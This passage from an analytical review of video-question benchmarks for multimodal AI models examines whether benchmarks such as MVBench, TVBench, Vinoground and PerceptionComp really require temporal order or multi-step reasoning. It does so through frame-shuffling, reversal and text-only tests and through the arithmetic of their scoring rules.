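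A model can also think for longer without writing out its reasoning. An and colleagues built VLoop, a model that passes the question through its middle layers up to two extra times, using the stored frames on each pass, and writes only the answer. It scored 69.8% on MVBench, 7.2 points above the untrained model. About 3 of those points came from the training questions, since the direct-answer version gained as much. Another 3.2 came with the looping design, and the last point with further reinforcement learning. Extra computation apparently does raise MVBench scores, even if writing out the reasoning doesn't.

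Whether that computation is reasoning is less clear. Across MVBench and TVBench, the tasks that gained most from extra passes included moving direction and unexpected action, which depend largely on recognising what happens. Accuracy fell on questions about when an action occurs or the order in which written characters appear. The extra passes may partly be helping the model connect what it has already encoded with the right option, which is the very thing that models failed to do with direction of movement. (Luo and Grauman worked on both this paper and *When Thinking Drifts*, and each paper promotes a remedy for ordinary written reasoning.)

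*PerceptionComp* gives the clearest evidence that a benchmark can require several steps even when thinking doesn't raise a model's score. Its questions all combine several conditions, but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.8%, against 34.1% for the version that answers directly. Thinking did help the larger models, by 1.3 points at 30B and 4.2 at 235B. The absence of a benefit on MVBench therefore doesn't prove that its questions can be answered without multi-step reasoning.

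### Models with a thinking mode

Newer models have had much more training in reasoning, and their results are more favourable to step-by-step thinking. *ORDO* includes a fairly clean comparison, because Qwen3.5-9B can answer with its thinking mode on or off. Thinking added 6.8 points on TOMATO, 5.7 on TVBench and 3.4 on TempCompass, but lowered the score by 2.6 points on MotionBench, another test of movement. The model averaged around 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer with thinking on, and three or four with it off. If it ran past its limit while thinking, the researchers used its direct answer instead, which protected the thinking score somewhat.

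In November 2026, Cores and colleagues added newer models to their results for TVBench, a benchmark whose answers are meant to depend on the order of events. With thinking enabled, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 79%. These scores alone don't show how much the thinking added, because newer models may also be better at perceiving movement.

Qwen3.5-9B's gain from thinking does not show that TVBench requires multi-step reasoning. A model with weak perception of movement can sometimes compensate by writing down where an object is in each frame and comparing the positions, whereas a person simply sees the object move left. In the *ORDO* experiments, training Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 synthetic clips of movement raised its direct TVBench score by 6.3 points in the same comparison, slightly more than thinking did. The benefit of thinking therefore depends on what the model can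 already do without it, so it isn't a fixed measure of how many steps a question requires.

The effect of step-by-step thinking also depends on the kind of video. On *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6% and the direct version 46.2%. On *PerceptionComp*, the two scored almost the same. These versions were trained separately, so differences between them can come from training as well as reasoning. The gain on *DataVista* was largest on the second of three levels, where accuracy without subtitles rose from 28.5% to 51.5%. On the third level, which requires judgements about the narrative, the 32B model did slightly worse with thinking. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can read the evidence reliably, as with figures on a screen, but does little when the evidence is a half-hidden object in a crowded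 street.

Step-by-step thinking sometimes improves one ability and worsens others. *TempCloze* (2026) tests whether models can identify the missing middle of a video. Qwen3-VL-32B's thinking version gained 14.5 points on timing, but lost 26.3 on matching the content and 37.5 on following how the events progress. An average of the three scores would hide the gain in timing.

### How long people take

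People might be a better guide than models to what a question requires. *PerceptionComp* reports how long people took to answer questions from several benchmarks when they could rewatch the videos. They took more than ten times as long on PerceptionComp's own questions as on those in Video-MME, more than five times as long as on Video-Holmes or LongVideoBench, and more than twice as long as on VideoMMMU. Longer videos don't explain this, since most of PerceptionComp's videos last no more than ten minutes.

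People's short answer times on Video-MME are some evidence that they don't deliberate much over its questions, which agrees with the finding that written reasoning rarely helps there. A quick answer could still involve a short inference like the one about the bookmark. The times are evidence about MVBench and Perception Test only by analogy.

Long answering times are harder to interpret because they include reading the question, finding the right moments and rechecking them, as well as drawing conclusions. A question that sends someone back to three crowded scenes could take minutes but require only one easy inference. *PerceptionComp*'s other human result suggests that much of the time is spent looking. Ordinary participants who could rewatch the video scored 85.1%. When people could watch only once, accuracy fell to 19.0%, about what guessing would give, because even extra time to think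 could not make up for the evidence they lacked.

A study could separate these better by asking different questions about the same clip. Everyone would watch the man fill the jars and make his tea, and the researchers would record time spent rewatching separately from the time between the last look and the answer. If people then took longer on the question about the tea than on the one about the wave and the sneeze, the video's length or clutter could hardly explain the difference. People might still take longer because they have to remember three events instead of two.

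## Redesigns that make the order of events decide the answer

Shuffling the frames barely lowers some models' scores on MVBench, partly because a model can answer many of its questions without knowing the order of events. In 2024, Cores and colleagues released TVBench together with their criticism of MVBench. They tried to write questions that a model can answer only if it knows that order.

### TVBench's two rules

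TVBench's first rule is that the wrong options must be plausible to someone who has recognised everything in the clip but doesn't know the order. In one MVBench question about how the scenes change, the answer is "From prison to the bus" and a distractor is "From work to the gym". Anyone who sees a prison in a single frame can pick the right one. TVBench keeps the video, the question and the correct option, but its only distractor is "From the bus to prison". Both options now name the same two places, so the solver has to know which came first.

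The second rule is that the text of the question and options must not give the answer away. TVBench asks which part of the video is amusing, and the options are always the beginning, the middle, the end and the whole video. A question about what is funny about a dog would break this rule if only one option mentioned a dog.

The team wrote a fixed template for each of ten tasks:

| Task | What the solver has to say | Options | Questions |
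|---|---|---|---|
| Action count | How many times a person repeats an action | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 536 |
| Object count | How many objects of some kind are moving at a given moment | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 148 |
| Action sequence | What the person did first | Two actions that both happen | 437 |
| Object shuffle | Where a hidden object ends up | First, second or third from the left | 225 |
| Scene transition | How the scenes change | The same two places in either order | 185 |
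| Action localization | When an action happens | Beginning, middle, end, throughout | 160 |
| Action antonym | Which action the person performs | An action and its opposite | 320 |
| Unexpected action | Where the amusing or surprising part is | Beginning, middle, end, throughout | 82 |
| Egocentric sequence | The order of steps in a first-person video | The right order and three altered versions | 200 |
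| Moving direction | Which way an object moves | Four diagonal directions | 232 |

Six of the tasks use the same options for every question, and the team balanced the answer key so that each option is right equally often. Always answering "3" to the action count questions therefore scores 25%, compared with 45% on MVBench. For object count, the team chose clips in which the number of moving objects changes, so ignoring the words "when the video begins" leads to the wrong number.

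Cores and colleagues also left out tasks that reward outside knowledge, such as episodic reasoning, which uses questions about television series. Action prediction, egocentric navigation and counterfactual inference are missing too. Object shuffle is the only one left of the five MVBench tasks that plausibly require several steps, or at least an inference beyond the clip.

### What happens when the clips run backwards

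To check the design, the team gave models the same reduced inputs as on MVBench. The table shows how Tarsier-34B's TVBench score builds up. Its last two columns show how much each stage contributes to the model's final margin over chance on each benchmark.

| What the model received | TVBench score | Points added | Share on TVBench | Share on MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% | | | |
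| Question and options | 34.4% | 1.1 | 5% | 21% |
| One random frame as well | 35.0% | 0.6 | 3% | 23% |
| All the frames, shuffled | 38.0% | 3.0 | 14% | 40% |
| All the frames, in order | 55.5% | 17.5 | 79% | 16% |

With reversed frames, Tarsier-34B scored 27.2%, which is below chance and more informative than a fall to chance would have been. If a clip shows a man putting on a jacket, the reversed clip shows him taking it off, but the answer key still says he puts it on. A model that ignores order will give the same answer both times and keep its score, while a model that can't interpret reversed video will fall to about chance. A model can only do worse than chance by following the direction of events, which now leads it to the option marked wrong.

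For a two-option question whose answer flips when the clip is reversed, the size of the fall is predictable. A model that is right with probability p on normal clips, and follows what it sees equally well on reversed ones, should score

reversed score = 1 − p

Tarsier-34B scored 84.4% on the action antonym task, so the formula predicts 15.6% on reversed clips. It scored 19.1%. On scene transition, it scored 31.9%, compared with a prediction of 22.2%. The four-option moving direction task shows the same effect. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 4.3%, where chance is 25%.

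For action sequence, the formula predicts 18.3%, far below the model's actual score of 45.1%. One reason may be that reversing a clip changes the actions as well as their order. Someone picking up a blanket now seems to put it down, so neither option describes the clip. Models may also be able to answer some of the questions from a single frame, since Tarsier-34B scored 61.0% and GPT-4o scored 62.1% when given one random frame, compared with 50% for chance.

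The antonym result also helps explain why reversing MVBench's clips made no difference to Tarsier-34B. On TVBench's reversed antonym clips, the model chose the action actually shown about four times out of five. It is therefore less likely, at least for actions that look natural in reverse, that the model simply assumed events had happened in their usual direction. A fault in MVBench's options is a more likely explanation.

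The overall figures don't show that this check is uninformative for two tasks, though. Even with the frames in order, Tarsier-34B scored 32.1% on object shuffle and 24.5% on egocentric sequence, both about what guessing would give. Shuffling can't lower a score that is already at chance, so the experiment can't show whether those two tasks depend on order. They probably do, but this remains untested for object shuffle, the task most likely to require several steps.

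### TVBench scores in late 2026

In 2024, most of the models that Cores and colleagues tested scored within ten points of chance. The top scores among the results they added in November 2026 are much higher. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest at 87.35%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (86.82%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (86.71%). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had the best score of any model with downloadable weights, at 79.09%. People scored 94.8% on a sample of 400 questions. Corrected for guessing with the earlier formula, Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about 81%, compared with a third for Tarsier-34B.

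These comparisons are approximate because the new results cover 2,525 questions rather than the original 2,654, and because models received frames at different rates and resolutions. But neither difference could plausibly explain a rise of more than 30 points.

A stronger model might have used a shortcut that Tarsier-34B didn't, and the November results don't include shuffled or reversed clips. Song and colleagues provide a partial check by testing Gemini 3.5 Flash on a sample of 300 questions. It scored 63% with 32 frames in order and 30% with a single frame. With the frames shuffled, it kept 48% of its normal accuracy, scoring about 30%, slightly below chance. On MVBench, it kept 75% of its accuracy after shuffling. TVBench therefore still seems to work as intended, at least with a model from the middle of this range.

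### Two videos, one set of words

Another way to make order matter is to show the same events in both orders. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) collected 500 pairs of short videos whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". GPT-4 wrote the caption pairs, and the researchers looked for real videos to match, first in an existing collection of clips and then on YouTube. They avoided reversed footage and clips joined from unrelated videos, because a model might detect that such footage looks unnatural without following the events.

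They scored the pairs in three ways:

- For the text score, the model sees one video and chooses between the two captions. It has to be right for both videos to earn the point.
- For the video score, it reads one caption and chooses between the two videos. It has to be right for both captions.
- For the group score, it has to get all four of these choices right.

Under this scoring, a model that always prefers "eats then watches TV" gets no credit, because it chooses that caption for both videos and is right about only one. GPT-4o did roughly this when it received no frames. Its text score was 10.0%, well below the 25% expected from two independent guesses.

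The published chance level for the group score, 16.67%, is misleading for most of the models tested. It applies to models that rate how well each caption fits each video. Those four ratings can come in 24 orders, and in four of them both correct matches rank above both wrong ones, which gives 4/24. A model that instead guesses A or B on four questions will get all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Several of the weakest models scored between 6% and 7%, which is about what guessing would produce, though the researchers describe such results as worse than chance.

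In 2024, GPT-4o had the best results without step-by-step prompting, with a text score of 54.0%, a video score of 38.2% and a group score of 24.6%. People scored 93.4%, 94.0% and 90.0%. More recently, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 82% of Song and colleagues' sample correctly. They scored each question separately, so chance was 50% and the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's. If 18% of answers are wrong, at most 36% of pairs can contain a mistake, so the equivalent paired score would be between 64% and 82%, which is still clear progress. Shuffling the frames reduced Gemini's accuracy to about 54%, close to guessing.

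In a minimal video pair, two very similar clips have opposite answers to the same question, so the text alone cannot favour the right answer overall. NaturalBench applies this idea to images, giving each question two images with different answers, and there is now a video version. In the same audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81% on the video version, where chance is 50%, and about 53% when the frames were shuffled.

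One of its questions uses reversed footage, in which a butterfly turns back into a chrysalis. Song and colleagues found that all nine open models they tested, and Claude Opus 5 when given a fixed set of frames, chose the option in which the insect becomes a butterfly. Three AI agents that could extract and inspect frames chose correctly. This is a single item from a set selected for difficulty, but it suggests that reversed footage, which can give the answer away by looking unnatural, can also expose models that answer from how such events usually go.

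### TOMATO and the need for many frames

TOMATO (2024) proposed several measures of how much its questions depend on time. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of them are "Multi-Frame Gain" and "Frame Order Sensitivity". Multi-Frame Gain concerns what a model gains from seeing several frames instead of one, and Frame Order Sensitivity concerns how much its answers depend on the order of those frames. Separate measures are useful because a question can need several frames without needing them in order, as the speed questions in TempCompass did.

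*The Shape of Time* (2026) reproduces one of TOMATO's questions, about which way a person's hand moved. The options are not moving at all, left, right, first right then left, and first left then right. A single frame can't show which is correct. The last two options contain the same movements, so a solver who notices both still has to know which came first.

Song and colleagues' results allow a rough version of both comparisons with a 2026 model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13% on TOMATO from one frame and 43% from 32 frames in order, a gain of 30 points. Shuffling the frames reduced its score to about 28%, so roughly half of that gain depended on order. The single-frame score is below chance, which is about 20%, possibly because a still picture makes "not moving at all" look like a good answer when it is usually wrong.

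This model scores 43% on TOMATO, which remains much harder for it than TVBench. The survey reports an original gap of 57.3% between people and models. But low scores make the shuffle result harder to interpret. The *ORDO* experiments showed that sensitivity to frame order on TOMATO depends on the model's training as well as on the questions.

### Screening questions during construction

TVBench relies on its templates to produce questions that depend on the order of events. A designer can also test what each question requires and label it accordingly. *DementiaCare-Bench*, which Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues released in September 2026, takes this second approach. It has 2,023 questions about 94 clips from caregiver-training videos, in which actors play the people with dementia.

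The order of events matters in caregiving because the same behaviour can have different causes. If a person pushes a caregiver's hand away just after the caregiver reaches for their arm without warning, they are probably startled. If nothing came before the push, pain is more likely, and the caregiver should respond differently.

One AI model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote the questions, and another, GPT-4o, tried to answer each of them under four conditions: with no frames, with one frame, with all the sampled frames shuffled, and with the same frames in order. Each condition ran five times with the options rearranged, and GPT-4o passed only if it was right every time. The question then received one of three labels, according to the least information that was enough:

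- "LLM-Answerable" means that GPT-4o passed without any frames.
- "Semantic" means that it needed one frame or shuffled frames.
- "Temporal" means that it passed only with the frames in order.

The researchers discarded questions that GPT-4o couldn't pass under any condition.

They had written 77.7% of the questions to require ordered frames, but only 34.8% received that label. GPT-4o could answer about half of the questions with no frames at all. The team attributes this to the question-writing model working from a written record of each clip, since questions written from a description tend to be answerable from text. Many other benchmarks also have language models write questions from captions or annotations, so their designers may be overestimating how much order matters too, though this ratio can't be applied to them.

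The best of 12 current models reached 85% overall, but accuracy was 17 points lower on average on the questions labelled as requiring the ordered clip. The benchmark also includes 38 incidents filmed twice, once with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and once with the response experts recommend. Both clips come with the same question about whether the response was appropriate. A leading open model scored at chance on these questions.

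Requiring five correct answers in a row keeps luck out. With four options, a model that guesses will pass about once in a thousand attempts. But the rule can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose GPT-4o has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly with ordered frames and an 80% chance with shuffled ones. It then passes the ordered condition with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the shuffled condition with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it fails with one frame or none, the question has about a 52% chance of receiving the "Temporal" label:

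0.77 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.52

Yet four times out of five, the model could have answered the question without knowing the order of events, so the true share of questions that need order may be even lower than 34.8%.

### What filtering costs

The labels also depend on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A newer model might find the answer in a single frame or work out the original order from shuffled frames. GPT-4o also made poor use of extra frames on MVBench, so some of the questions Sheikholeslami and colleagues discarded may have depended on order in a way GPT-4o couldn't detect.

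At least every question they kept is one that some model can answer from the ordered clip. Filters that only remove questions lack this safeguard. If a designer deletes every question a model can answer from shuffled frames, the remaining questions will include those that need order, but also those that depend on tiny details, are confusingly worded or have a wrong answer key. A filter can also delete sound questions by chance, since a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

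Questions with wrong answer keys are particularly likely to survive the filter. A model that finds the true answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the filter tends to keep the question. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key. If the filter removes 76% of the questions but none of those 20, they will be 20 of the remaining 240, and the share of faulty questions will rise from 2% to about 8%.

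Song and colleagues also built a benchmark of their own from a pool of existing questions, and their filter removed 76% of the distinct questions in that pool. It removed questions that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL could answer from the text, the options or one frame. It also removed those that a 2-billion-parameter version could answer from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in order. Because the test included ordered frames, the filter also removed questions for being easy, even if a model had answered them in the intended way.

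On the 840 questions in the final benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 9.5% with video and 1.4% without. The 1.4% is far below what guessing would normally give because the filter had already removed the questions this model could answer without video. Song and colleagues acknowledge that filtering against one family of models can be unfair to that family, and they exclude Qwen3-VL-8B when checking whether their benchmark ranks models in the same order as other benchmarks.

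Human volunteers scored only 55.0% on the same benchmark, which could mean the questions were hard or faulty. Before making the final selection, the team had Claude Opus 5 check the answers to the 3,000 hardest candidate questions against the frames. An agent using GPT-6-Astra later scored 79.3%, which would be very unlikely if a large share of the answers were wrong. Most of the questions are therefore probably sound, but a designer without a model that strong would have had trouble determining this.

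TVBench avoids much of this problem because no model decided which questions to keep. However, its templates cover only the kinds of order that fit fixed wording.

### Seeing an order at a glance

A question can depend entirely on order and still require very little reasoning. TVBench's "What did the person do first?" is the same kind of question as the one about the wave and the sneeze. A viewer can see a man take off his jacket without having to infer it from earlier conclusions.

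Zhang, Cai and Lee make a similar point about the largest category in their benchmark, 257 of the 500 pairs, where the only question is which of two or more actions came first. They think these pairs require less "logical comprehension", because the actions need not be related, than pairs in which one event leads to another. Models did worse on the latter, but they did best on pairs in which the camera angle or the whole background changes. How easy the change is to see could therefore explain the results just as well as logic does.

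The caption test supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 79% of the Vinoground questions in Song and colleagues' sample from written descriptions of 32 frames, each based on a single frame. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82% with the frames themselves, though the small gap could be misleading because the models differ. Still, it seems that most of these questions can be answered by recognising what each frame shows and noting which came first. Captions fell further behind frames on TVBench (56% against 63%) and TOMATO (30% against 43%), probably because a description of a single frame rarely captures movement. That makes those two benchmarks more demanding tests of perception, but not necessarily of reasoning.

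Order can also matter in a question that does take several steps. If the man in the kitchen had swapped the empty jars before filling them, and not afterwards, his tea would contain sugar instead of salt. The two clips would show the same events in a different order, and a solver would still have to connect the packet, the jar and the spoon. But few of TVBench's questions are like this. Object shuffle is the closest, and it is one of ten equally weighted tasks. A model that answered everything else correctly and guessed on that task would score

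(9 × 100% + 33.3%) / 10 ≈ 93%

The corresponding figure for MVBench was 82%, so multi-step reasoning can affect the overall score even less on TVBench. Gemini 4 Carbon could have scored 87.35% while guessing where the hidden object went.

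## Redesigns that require several steps and causal links

Only one of TVBench's ten tasks plausibly requires several steps, so a model could track the order of events well and still reason badly. Other designers have tried to write questions that always require several steps. Some spread the evidence across the video, while others check a model's steps along with its answer, score linked questions together, or generate clips whose logic they control. Most of their published scores predate models such as Gemini 4 and probably understate what the best models can do now.

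### Spreading the evidence across the video

One example in *PerceptionComp* asks which floor a person last appeared on before dropping their apartment keys, as opposed to their office keys. To answer it, a solver has to:

1. tell the two sets of keys apart;
2. find the moment when the apartment keys fall;
3. go back to the person's last appearance before that;
4. work out from the layout of the building which floor it was.

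Each step depends on the one before, so a solver who confuses the keys will look for the wrong moment and probably name the wrong floor, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

PerceptionComp's annotators also checked that every condition in a question was needed to answer it. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a car that is parked outside a bakery, has a roof rack and later passes the camera. If only one car in the video had a roof rack, the other two conditions would be unnecessary, and the annotators would have to rewrite or drop the question. They took all five answer options from the same category, such as colours or objects, and kept each to a word or a very short phrase. Each of the 1,114 questions took 10 to 20 minutes to write.

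The best model tested by March 2026, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 45.96%, where chance is 20%. Experts with unlimited time and rewatching could reach 100%.

MMR-V spreads its evidence even more widely. Each of its 1,257 questions typically depends on about 12 frames spanning some 60% of the video. Zhu and colleagues call a question explicit if the video shows everything needed to answer it. One such question depends on noticing two lighters hidden in a hand. Implicit questions are about hidden meaning, such as a metaphor or the theme of a film. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best published score, 64.3%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

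The models did better on the implicit questions, which ask about hidden meanings, than on the explicit ones, which ask about details such as a lighter. Gemma-3-27b scored 46.5% on the implicit questions and 30.3% on the explicit ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 38.0% and 26.3%. A model trained on a lot of writing about films can probably guess a theme from a few hints, but it can't learn from that writing what somebody in a video is holding.

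Video-Holmes (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests multi-step temporal and causal inference with questions about 270 short films. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a model given 32 frames per film scored 68%, compared with 17% for chance.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A model can pick the right option by luck or for a bad reason, however many steps a question takes. MINERVA (Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a written reasoning trace for each question, which researchers can compare with a model's reasoning. VCR-Bench (Qi and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates a model's written reasoning, in addition to its answer. The audit measured 66% accuracy on VCR-Bench's answers alone, where chance is 24%.

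Written reasoning can sound convincing without matching the video. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to point to its evidence. One of its questions is why a woman stopped. She was waiting for a child who had bent down. The question mentions the woman but not the child, so the model must find the cause and connect it to the effect. Along with its answer, it must give a start and end time for each piece of evidence, a written reason, and a box around the relevant person or object for each second.

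The score for timing is the time that the model's interval shares with the correct one, divided by the time that either covers. If the child bends down from second 4 to second 8 and the model says 6 to 10, they share two seconds out of six:

timing score = 2 / 6 ≈ 33%

The full score multiplies this by how well the boxes overlap. If they overlap by half, the model gets about 17% for the child. The benchmark averages over every person and object in the causal chain, so a model that fails to locate the woman scores about 8% overall.

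An answer counts as faithful if it is correct and its evidence scores above a set threshold.

| | Correct answers | Correct with well-located evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, text only | 23.1% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.3% | 7.6% |
| People | 91.9% | – |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the most correct answers, but GPT-5 supported more of its answers with well-located evidence. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this.

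Zhang and colleagues call a correct answer with badly located evidence "spurious", and 42.3% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers fit that description. The term is probably too harsh for most of them. Corrected for guessing, the model's accuracy was about 40%, so lucky guesses on the other 60% of questions would account for about 10 points. Text clues can't explain many more, since the model scored only 6.4 points above chance without the video. In most of the remaining cases, the model presumably detected something relevant but couldn't locate it precisely in time and space. People often understand why someone stopped but can't draw accurate boxes from memory, and drawing boxes is itself a perceptual skill.

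The team's most useful idea may be how they filtered questions. They masked the parts of each video that contained the supposed evidence, then had a model try to answer. If the model succeeded, either the chain was missing something or the question had a shortcut, so they discarded the question. A single-frame or shuffle test can show that a question needs more than one image or an order, but not that it needs the particular evidence its author had in mind. After the masking check, a text-only check and a human review, 40% of the original questions remained.

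CaST-Bench also shows that a causal question doesn't need a long video. Its clips average under 14 seconds, shorter than Perception Test's. The chains are short too, averaging 2.36 pieces of evidence, so many questions require one link between a cause and an effect.

### Scoring linked questions together

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) breaks a difficult problem into separate questions. It has four questions for each of its 800 videos and eight options for each question. In one group, a character fakes their own death, and the questions follow the steps a viewer might take:

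1. What suggests that the character has died?
2. Which details don't fit with a real death?
3. Why would the character stage it?
4. What follows from all this?

In groups like this one, called coherence groups, only the correct answers before the first mistake count. A model that misses the third question, about the purpose of the trick, but gets the other three right receives credit for only the first two. Its correct conclusion doesn't count because the model got wrong a step that should have led to it.

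Other groups test one ability in several ways, for example with questions about the order of exercises in a fitness video and the order of movements within one exercise. For these consistency groups, the score is

group score = (N / 4)²

where N is the number of correct answers. Four correct answers score 100%, three score 56%, two score 25% and one scores 6%.

The benchmark also sorts its questions into three levels. These are the group scores, with and without the soundtrack:

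| Level | What it covers | Gemini-3-Pro with sound | Gemini-3-Pro without sound | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gathering information | Recognising things, matching sound to picture, counting | 64.0 | 43.2 | 94.8 |
| 2. Change over time | Actions, order, causes | 50.0 | 45.4 | 91.1 |
| 3. Complex reasoning | Plots, social behaviour, physical possibilities | 40.6 | 30.2 | 87.9 |
| All levels | | 49.4 | 38.2 | 90.7 |

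Gemini-3-Pro was the best of the models tested. Its ordinary accuracy with sound was 66.1%, and the Video-MME team attributes the gap between that and 49.4 to inconsistency across related questions. Most of the gap is just arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are unrelated, its expected score on a consistency group is

p² + p(1 − p)/4

For Gemini-3-Pro, with p = 0.661, the formula gives 49.3%, and the actual score on consistency groups was 50.8. For GPT-5, with an accuracy of 55.6%, the formula gives 37.1%, and the actual score was 37.4. So these models' mistakes were spread across groups about as their accuracy would predict. The squared score is stricter than accuracy, but by itself it adds little information.

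The team also argues that models fail at Level 3 partly because mistakes in perception and timing carry over from the lower levels. This is plausible, but falling scores alone don't establish it. The higher levels may simply contain harder questions, and people also did worse at Level 3. Without sound, Gemini-3-Pro did slightly better at Level 2 than at Level 1, so a higher level isn't always harder for a model. The coherence groups could provide better evidence because they show where a model first goes wrong within the same story.

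### Generating clips with known logic

Researchers can't easily add one more step to a film and keep everything else the same. Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the 3,750 test clips in *Video-MME-Logical*, which cover 25 kinds of task. They therefore know every event in each clip and can control the number of events.

One task is the shell game. Suppose a ball starts under the left-hand cup of three, and someone then makes four swaps:

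| Swap | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Left and middle | Middle |
| Middle and right | Right |
| Left and middle | Right |
| Left and right | Left |

The correct answer is "left", but missing the last swap gives "right". An easy clip has four swaps in 10 seconds and a hard one has eight in 20, so the pace is the same. Models received two frames per second, or about five per swap if the swaps fill the clip, so they are unlikely to miss a swap just because it falls between frames.

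| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all tasks | 98.4% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, all tasks | 33.1% | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 31.7% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, state tracking only | 14.0% | 9.8% | 3.0% |

(The published overall score for Gemini-3.1 Pro is 28.6%, but its scores on the three levels average 25.9%.)

State tracking includes the shell game and other tasks that require remembering something hidden. Some scores are so low that the answer format may partly explain them. The grader accepts only exact matches inside a special tag, and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.0% overall. A model guessing at random in the correct format would presumably get some multiple-choice questions right.

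For eight kinds of task, Kwan and colleagues also recorded the intermediate states, such as the ball's starting position and the time of each swap. Researchers can use these to tell whether a model misread a swap or listed every swap correctly and then lost track of the ball.

Training on 375,000 generated examples similar to the test clips raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 11.9% to 40%, well above Gemini-3.1 Pro, and more examples brought no clear further gain. The 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have become a better general reasoner than Gemini-3.1 Pro, so scores here may partly reflect how familiar a model is with this kind of clip.

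### Questions that need reasoning but not the video

The most serious objection to several of these benchmarks is that models can do well on them without the video. The table shows results from Song and colleagues, including MVBench for comparison and SciVideoBench, a benchmark of questions about scientific videos. The last column is the margin over chance with text alone divided by the margin over chance with 32 frames.

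| Benchmark | Chance | Text only | One frame | 32 frames | Share of the margin from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR-V | 10% | 47% | 40% | 56% | 81% |
| SciVideoBench | 10% | 54% | 52% | 65% | 80% |
| Video-Holmes | 17% | 54% | 58% | 68% | 74% |
| VCR-Bench | 24% | 45% | 47% | 66% | 50% |
| MVBench | 29% | 39% | 42% | 69% | 26% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 13% | 19% | 17% | 36% | 25% |
| PerceptionComp | 20% | 7% | 5% | 13% | – |

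By this measure, three benchmarks designed to test harder reasoning depend on the video much less than MVBench does. Each row is based on about 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise, but the gap between 26% and 74–81% is far too large for that.

If anything, the table overstates how much MMR-V depends on the video. The audit tested two models on the text alone, and the stronger one scored 56.0%, as much as the other model scored with the video. Of 277 questions that the same model answered with and without the video, adding the video corrected 57 wrong answers but made 32 right answers wrong.

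A question can take several steps and still not need the video if its text supplies the evidence. For example, the question about the kitchen clip could read: "A man fills the left jar with salt and the right jar with sugar, swaps the jars, and puts a spoonful from the right jar in his tea. What does he stir in?" A solver still has to infer that the salt is now on the right and that the tea therefore contains salt, but doesn't need to watch the clip. Real questions rarely give away this much, but a question about a complicated plot often has to describe a good part of it to be clear.

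The answer options can also provide evidence. One MMR-V question asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic titles about ratings, technology or the workplace, and the other is "Black Mirror - Social Credit System". Both text-only readers correctly chose that one. Noticing what the other options have in common and that this one stands out takes some reasoning, but about how people write questions rather than about the video.

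An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests how much MMR-V's answer options help. GPT-4o first answered 100 of the questions in its own words, and human checkers accepted only 17% of its answers. It scored 59% on the same questions when given options, with the most confusing set of distractors the team had. If it had known 17% of the answers and guessed among ten options on the rest, it would have scored about 25%. The checkers may have rejected some reasonable interpretations, since a metaphor can have more than one. But 34 points is a large gap to explain that way, so the options probably helped the model considerably.

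A model can get much of the rest from general knowledge. A character who fakes their own death usually wants to escape or deceive someone, so a model can rule out many motives without seeing the film. Likewise, a model that knows a laboratory procedure may be able to predict what a scientist in a SciVideoBench clip will do next, or explain why. This reasoning may be sound, and it often takes several steps.

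Blind scores show that a model can get many of these questions right by reasoning about the text, not that the questions require no reasoning. This is a problem if people quote the score as a measure of reasoning about video. Models' written reasoning also suggests that they rely on the text. Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of responses to MMR-V and found that only about 10% of the written reasoning analysed anything visual, while most of it was about the question and the options.

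### Benchmarks that resist text-only guessing

Video-MME-v2 excludes questions that Gemini-3-Pro could answer from the text alone. Each question's eight options are similar in length, and at least one distractor fits most of the evidence but contradicts a detail in the video. Knowing how stories usually go doesn't help much if two options are equally plausible. A text-only model scored 19% on the benchmark, not far above chance, while a model that saw the video scored 36%.

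The protection isn't complete, since the stronger text-only reader scored 29%. Newer models may well do better still, as happened with the original VideoMME.

PerceptionComp's results, 7% without the video and 13% with it, are weak evidence that its questions need the video, even though they look like the best in the table. Both scores are below the 20% expected from random guessing. A model guessing at random on 300 questions would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 7% or lower, so something other than ignorance must be lowering the score. The model may often have failed to choose an option in a form the grader could read, and the audit's rules flag such a low score as a possible problem with the answer format.

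*PerceptionComp* gives reasons to think that its questions depend on the video. The answer options are short and similar, so they offer few clues. People who had the full question but could watch only once did no better than guessing, and GPT-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B improved when they received more frames.

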